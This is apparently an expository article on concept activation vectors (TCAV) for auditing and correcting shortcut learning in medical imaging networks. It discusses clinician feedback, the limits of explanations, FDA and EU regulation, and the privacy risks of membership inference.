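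Sparse autoencoder features need names too, and both medical studies automated the naming. Wesp and colleagues used a large language model to describe the features, and Renzulli and colleagues used MedGemma, a medical model from Google. The generated name may be a medical term when a plain one would fit, as happened with "purpura" and "ink". A careful auditor would show clinicians the images without the proposed name, ask them what the images have in common, and then test that property by changing it in other images.

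In their 2023 audit of five skin-image classifiers, DeGrave and colleagues used a generative model to alter photographs until a classifier's prediction changed, then asked dermatologists to describe the differences. The dermatologists identified reasonable features, such as the pigmentation of the lesion, and undesirable ones, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

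Counterfactual images revealed the role of colour balance without anyone having to list it beforehand, and physicians could describe the change in their own terms. Janizek and colleagues argue that such methods struggle when many pixels have to change, such as when replacing the background body part. But colour balance also affects the whole photograph, so the difficulty may depend more on how complicated the change is than on how many pixels it affects. Counterfactual images also take more of the physicians' time than a ranking does. An auditor could use the ranking to search widely, then have clinicians review generated images for only the most worrying results.

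### Training the shortcut away

Once an auditor has found a shortcut, its CAV can also help the developer to correct the network. *Navigating Neural Space* uses a method called Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation, which continues training with an extra penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda \big(\nabla h(f_l(x)) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $v$ is the artifact's CAV, so the penalty is the square of the conceptual sensitivity. Squaring penalizes positive and negative sensitivities equally, and the network can reduce the penalty only by responding less to movement along $v$.

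The effect is easiest to see when only a weighted sum follows the layer. With weights $u$ = (1, −1) and $v$ = (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 0.2. Removing the part of $u$ that points along $v$ gives

$$u - (u \cdot v)\,v = (1, -1) - 0.2 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (0.84, -1.12)$$

and the new sensitivity is 0.84 × 0.8 − 1.12 × 0.6 = 0. If $v$ were slightly wrong, the network would lose some sensitivity to something else and keep some of the shortcut. Correction therefore needs an accurate direction even more than testing does.

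The table gives the results for the timestamp on skin images, using pattern CAVs. "Relevance" is the share of a saliency map that falls on the timestamp. Each cell gives the value without the penalty, then with it.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with a timestamp on every image | Relevance of the timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 82% → 80% | 28% → 69% | 0.62 → 0.26 |
| ResNet18 | 84% → 76% | 54% → 73% | 0.30 → 0.28 |
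| EfficientNet-B0 | 87% → 86% | 55% → 61% | 0.55 → 0.52 |

The correction worked well for VGG16, though the timestamp still lowered its accuracy by 11 points. A filter CAV from a support vector machine did much worse, with a relevance of 0.55 and an accuracy of 36% on images with the timestamp. The correction worked less well for the other two networks. ResNet18 lost 8 points on clean images, and EfficientNet-B0 still did far worse with the timestamp than without it.

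The results for real artifacts were modest too. With pattern CAVs, VGG16's accuracy rose from 75% to 79% on images with pasted plasters and from 72% to 79% on images with rulers. For skin markings it stayed at 75%. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on images with plasters fell slightly, from 82% to 79%. The researchers note that plasters already had little effect on this network, and that the software that cut out the plasters made mistakes.

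### Checking the correction

Another TCAV test can mislead a developer about how well the repair worked. In the timestamp experiment, it would have favoured the less effective correction. Correcting VGG16 with a filter CAV from logistic regression brought its TCAV score to within 0.07 of 0.5, compared with 0.10 for the pattern CAV. But the network's accuracy on images with the timestamp was only 37% with the filter CAV, compared with 69% with the pattern CAV.

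More generally, the same vector is unreliable for checking a correction because training can reduce the sensitivity along $v$ without removing the shortcut. Suppose a timestamp initially adds 1 to the first number in a layer, and the penalty removes the logit's dependence on that number. The earlier layers could learn to add the timestamp to the second number instead. The sensitivity along the old vector would then be zero, but the diagnosis would still depend on the timestamp. Fel and colleagues describe this kind of drift, as well as cases where the information remains in a form that no single direction can represent. After a correction, an auditor should compute a new vector and, above all, test images with the artifact added.

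The 2023 study by Yan and colleagues gives the user more control. Their method searches for possible confounders by looking for features that tend to occur together in skin images, and it uses CAVs to translate the network's activations into named concepts. A user can then write logical rules about which concepts the diagnosis may use. A rule such as "ignore dark corners" is easy to understand and to discuss with a dermatologist, but it acts on the vector labelled "dark corners", which may represent something else.

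All these corrections require someone to identify the shortcut first. Corbetta and colleagues try to avoid this requirement by steering the network towards clinical concepts during training. Their penalty is one minus the cosine of the angle between an image's activation and the closest combination of the clinical concept vectors, so an activation made up entirely of clinical concepts has no penalty. With a single concept vector (1, 0), the closest match to an activation of (3, 4) is (3, 0). The cosine between the two is 0.6, so the penalty is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

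They tested this on drawings in which every square had stripes during training but not afterwards. The penalty made the network significantly better at recognising squares without stripes. They also report better results on diabetic retinopathy, both with artificial shortcuts and on photographs from other sources.

The method could therefore suppress a shortcut that nobody has noticed, but it also discourages the network from using any valid sign missing from the list, such as loss of blood flow in the retina. If the "haemorrhage" vector also encoded image features produced by a clinic's camera, the penalty would not suppress that shortcut.

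## Can clinicians and regulators use the results?

Researchers usually judge TCAV results themselves. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, the researchers also sent five gastroenterologists explanations of an endoscopy network and asked which ones they would want. They also altered some images to check what the network relied on, and found a dependence that TCAV had missed.

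### An endoscopy network that responded to instruments

The network, a ResNet152, sorts images of the digestive tract into "normal" and "abnormal". The abnormal images show polyps, ulcerative colitis, haemorrhoids or one of two diseases of the oesophagus. The network classified 95.3% of held-out images correctly and 88.0% of 100 images from other datasets.

The researchers tested two concepts, polyps and instruments, using 20 pairs of example sets for each concept and 45 images per set. Polyps scored 1 for "abnormal" with every pair and 0 for "normal". Instruments had no significant effect on either class. The researchers had expected both results because every abnormal image in the test set contained a polyp, no normal image did, and instruments appeared in both classes.

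However, the polyp scores had to be 0 or 1 whatever the images showed, because the activations came from the last convolutional block, and in a standard ResNet152 only averaging and a weighted sum follow it. Still, all 20 polyp vectors fell on the same side, so the network probably does treat polyps as a sign of abnormality.

The score of 0 for "normal" adds very little to this. The network has two outputs, and their probabilities always add up to 1. In training, the slopes of the loss $L$ with respect to the two logits therefore cancel:

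$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\text{abnormal}}} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\text{normal}}} = 0$$

Each training step changes the two sets of output weights by equal and opposite amounts, so they end up nearly the negatives of each other. A vector that raises one logit therefore nearly always lowers the other.

The same layer makes the instrument result hard to interpret. Each of the 20 instrument vectors could only score 0 or 1, and even if 14 of them had the same score, a t-test against 0.5 would not be significant (p ≈ 0.07).

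Another method, Concept Relevance Propagation, suggested that the network did respond to instruments. It draws a separate heatmap for each grid in a layer, and in some normal images the grids that reacted to instruments counted towards "normal". To check, the researchers cut insertion tubes out of some images and pasted them into images without instruments. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal images rose from 94.9% to 96.7%. The tubes may have caused some of the fall by covering lesions, but that would not easily explain the rise.

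The researchers conclude that TCAV failed to identify how important instruments were. The instrument concept may have been too broad. Instruments marked with the number 20 were associated with "abnormal", whereas insertion tubes had the opposite association, so a single vector for all instruments would mix the two effects.

The researchers also used a prototype analysis, which groups images that the network classifies for similar reasons and shows a typical image from each group. One feature it found for normal images was a small green overlay showing the endoscope's position. Nobody had defined this overlay as a concept, so TCAV could not have found it. Polyps stained with blue dye formed their own group. One gastroenterologist pointed out that software often loses track of a polyp whose appearance changes during a procedure, and this network may have the same weakness.

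### What the gastroenterologists thought

All five were experienced endoscopists who knew something about machine learning. The table counts their overall impressions.

| Explanation | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Heatmaps for each concept | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Prototype maps | 3, plus 1 for development only | 0 | 1 |

One doctor liked how the TCAV plot summarised several values, while another found that it contained too little information. A third thought the scores were useful for checking whether the network used the right patterns. Only one of the five included TCAV among their preferred explanations, and that doctor wanted it alongside two kinds of heatmap. Another wanted no explanations during procedures.

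With a sample of five, the true share of gastroenterologists who would be positive about TCAV could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A bigger problem is that the five doctors' approval doesn't show that the scores were right. The scores matched their expectations, but the network was responding to insertion tubes in a way the scores did not show.

The researchers conclude that the methods do not yet meet the requirements for clinical use but can help developers and researchers.

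### A doctor with one patient

Suppose a network grades a patient's retinal photograph as 2, and 80% of the photographs it grades as 2 really are grade 2. Haemorrhages have a TCAV score of 0.9 for this grade, but that doesn't help a doctor judge whether this patient's grade is right. The score is the same for every patient, so the probability that it is correct is still 80%.

The score also comes from photographs that experts graded 2, but the doctor has a photograph that the network graded 2 and whose true grade nobody knows yet.

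Software could report the sensitivity for the patient's own photograph, but this wouldn't show whether the network had identified the lesions correctly. If the network mistook a cluster of microaneurysms for haemorrhages, its logit could still rise along the haemorrhage vector, as it does for an eye that has haemorrhages.

An estimate of uncertainty is closer to what the doctor needs. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes two common ways to get one. A deep ensemble compares the predictions of several separately trained networks, and Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through one network many times with different parts switched off. If the predictions vary a lot, the software can send the case to a specialist. These estimates can fail too, particularly on unfamiliar images, and networks that learned the same shortcut could agree on the wrong answer.

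Explanations can even do harm. Aktas and colleagues warn that they may strengthen automation bias, the tendency to follow software despite evidence against it. One of the gastroenterologists worried instead that a doctor might lose trust in a correct result because the heatmap highlights something the doctor would not have looked at.

### A developer and an assessor

A developer can make good use of an unreliable clue. In the endoscopy study, a few suspicious heatmaps led to the pasting experiment, and the developer could then collect more abnormal images that contain insertion tubes. If the clue had been wrong, the developer would have lost a few days' work. The developer also has the network's weights and training images, so can easily try other concepts and layers.

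An assessor who decides whether hospitals may use the network faces a different risk, because a falsely reassuring score can harm patients. The assessor also depends on the developer for access, since TCAV requires the network's internal activations and gradients, which companies often keep secret. For such closed products, Innani and colleagues recommend methods that hide parts of the image, because these need only the network's output. The pasting experiment also needs only the output, so an assessor could repeat it without the company's weights.

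If the company runs TCAV itself and submits the scores, it also chooses the concepts, the negative examples and the layer, all of which can change the result. The assessor would have to make these choices in advance, or at least ask for the results of every combination the company tried.

### How ready is TCAV?

In their August 2026 recommendations for computational pathology, Innani and colleagues describe TCAV as promising but "largely research-focused". They advise testing several sets of concept images at several layers, and using examples from different hospitals and scanners.

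Their advice on clinical use is harder to follow. In one place, they recommend concept-based methods, including TCAV, for routine diagnosis, because a pathologist can act on a statement like "this case is high-grade because of cribriform architecture and necrosis". (Cribriform glands have a sieve-like pattern.) But a TCAV score can't support such a statement about one case, because it describes a whole class. A concept bottleneck model could at least report which findings it predicted for that case. Elsewhere, they advise using only fast methods such as Grad-CAM once a product is in use, and keeping the more demanding tests for development.

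Reviews show that researchers often don't test their explanations. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (2026), examined 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024. In 178 of them, the researchers reported no validation of the explanations. Of the other 193, 104 relied on experts or users, 74 used a mixture of methods, and only 10 used quantitative measures alone. An earlier review, which Aktas and colleagues cite, covered studies up to January 2021 and found 179 radiology studies that used explanation methods. Only one formally measured the quality of the explanations.

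The two reviews cover different kinds of study, so they can't show how much practice has improved. Expert opinion mainly tests whether an explanation is plausible. The five gastroenterologists would count as expert validation of the TCAV scores, but only the pasting experiment exposed the problem.

### Should doctors rely on testing instead?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more trustworthy, more transparent or less biased. They want developers to validate a network's performance thoroughly on both their own data and data from elsewhere, which directly measures how often its diagnoses are right. An explanation can itself be wrong, and the doctor usually cannot tell when it is.

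*Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a 2021 article in *Science*, cautions against regulations that require post-hoc explanations. Many approved devices use networks that nobody can interpret directly, so a rule requiring explanations would in practice require post-hoc ones.

Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that assessed what AI tests for cancer biomarkers need. The panel classed performance, reliable reference diagnoses and generalisability as essential, but explainability only as recommended. Innani and colleagues argue that explanations are not always necessary but help to build trust, especially in high-stakes decisions. They write that in regulatory applications, explanations should support clinical validation, not replace it.

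One reply is that a performance test only covers situations that occur in the test data. For example, Nicolson and colleagues deliberately biased a chest X-ray network, and a test on data with the same bias would not have revealed the shortcut. Data from another hospital might have revealed it, but not if patients with atelectasis there usually had support devices too.

Good performance tests are also less common than the objection might suggest. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a review which found that only 33 of 717 radiology AI devices authorised in the United States had been tested prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrive. This is a reason to do more testing, but it doesn't make explanations more reliable.

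Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanation methods against such criticisms in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Ghassemi herself thinks explanations can and should help people audit and monitor these systems for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of her talks.

For TCAV, the objection is right about individual patients, since a class-wide score can't show which diagnoses are correct. In audits, explanations and performance tests can be used together. In the endoscopy study, the heatmaps suggested that insertion tubes mattered, and the researchers confirmed it when accuracy fell after they pasted in a tube. The heatmaps alone would have been weak evidence, but without them the researchers might never have thought to run that test.

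### American rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but Aktas and colleagues note that the exemption does not cover image analysis, even if the software explains its results.

In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency. The agencies ask developers to tell users about a device's intended use, performance, limitations and data, and to describe the model where appropriate.

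The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) contains more detailed recommendations on what developers should submit before they sell a device. It was still a draft in July 2026, marked "Not for implementation". The FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda, below its highest-priority topics.

The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a developer describes future changes to a device in advance. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. If the changes include retraining, the developer would have to repeat concept tests after every update, because retraining reversed some concept effects in the electrocardiogram experiments by Jennah and colleagues.

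### European rules

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. Developers will have to make these devices transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and provide instructions that cover performance, limitations, record-keeping and human oversight.

These obligations don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, the new date is 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the dates were postponed because the necessary standards and guidance were not ready. The EU's separate medical device regulations continue to apply alongside the Act, so a retinopathy network is still regulated in the meantime.

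The Act does not cover AI systems that developers build and use only for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This exemption would probably cover most of the networks in published TCAV studies.

Patients have no general right to a technical explanation of an AI result. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but Aktas and colleagues point out that this right doesn't cover medical devices. They also read the EU's data protection law as creating no universal right to such an explanation.

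Neither the American nor the European rules appear to require concept-level evidence. Innani and colleagues write that the rules do not specify what explainability evidence would be sufficient, so neither developers nor reviewers know what is needed. The researchers propose stricter requirements for riskier uses. For the riskiest, developers would have to use several explanation methods and show that the results hold across hospitals. Developers can already submit TCAV scores as supporting evidence, but reviewers have no official standard for judging them.

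### Privacy

Explanations can also reveal information about the patients whose images a developer used for training. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular image was in the training data. If all the training images came from one clinic, a successful attack could reveal that a person was treated there.

*Translating theory into practice* tested such attacks in 2023 on three types of network, using skin photographs, retinal photographs and artificial images. In theory, concept-based explanations could make a network up to 16% more vulnerable than heatmaps would. In more realistic attacks, the additional risk was negligible. These attacks use the explanation of an individual image, so publishing a single TCAV score for a whole class should reveal much less.

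The usual defence, differential privacy, limits how much each image can influence training and adds random noise. In this study, it made the concept vectors worse and sometimes made the network more vulnerable. A developer who uses it should therefore recheck both the vectors and the network's resistance to attacks.
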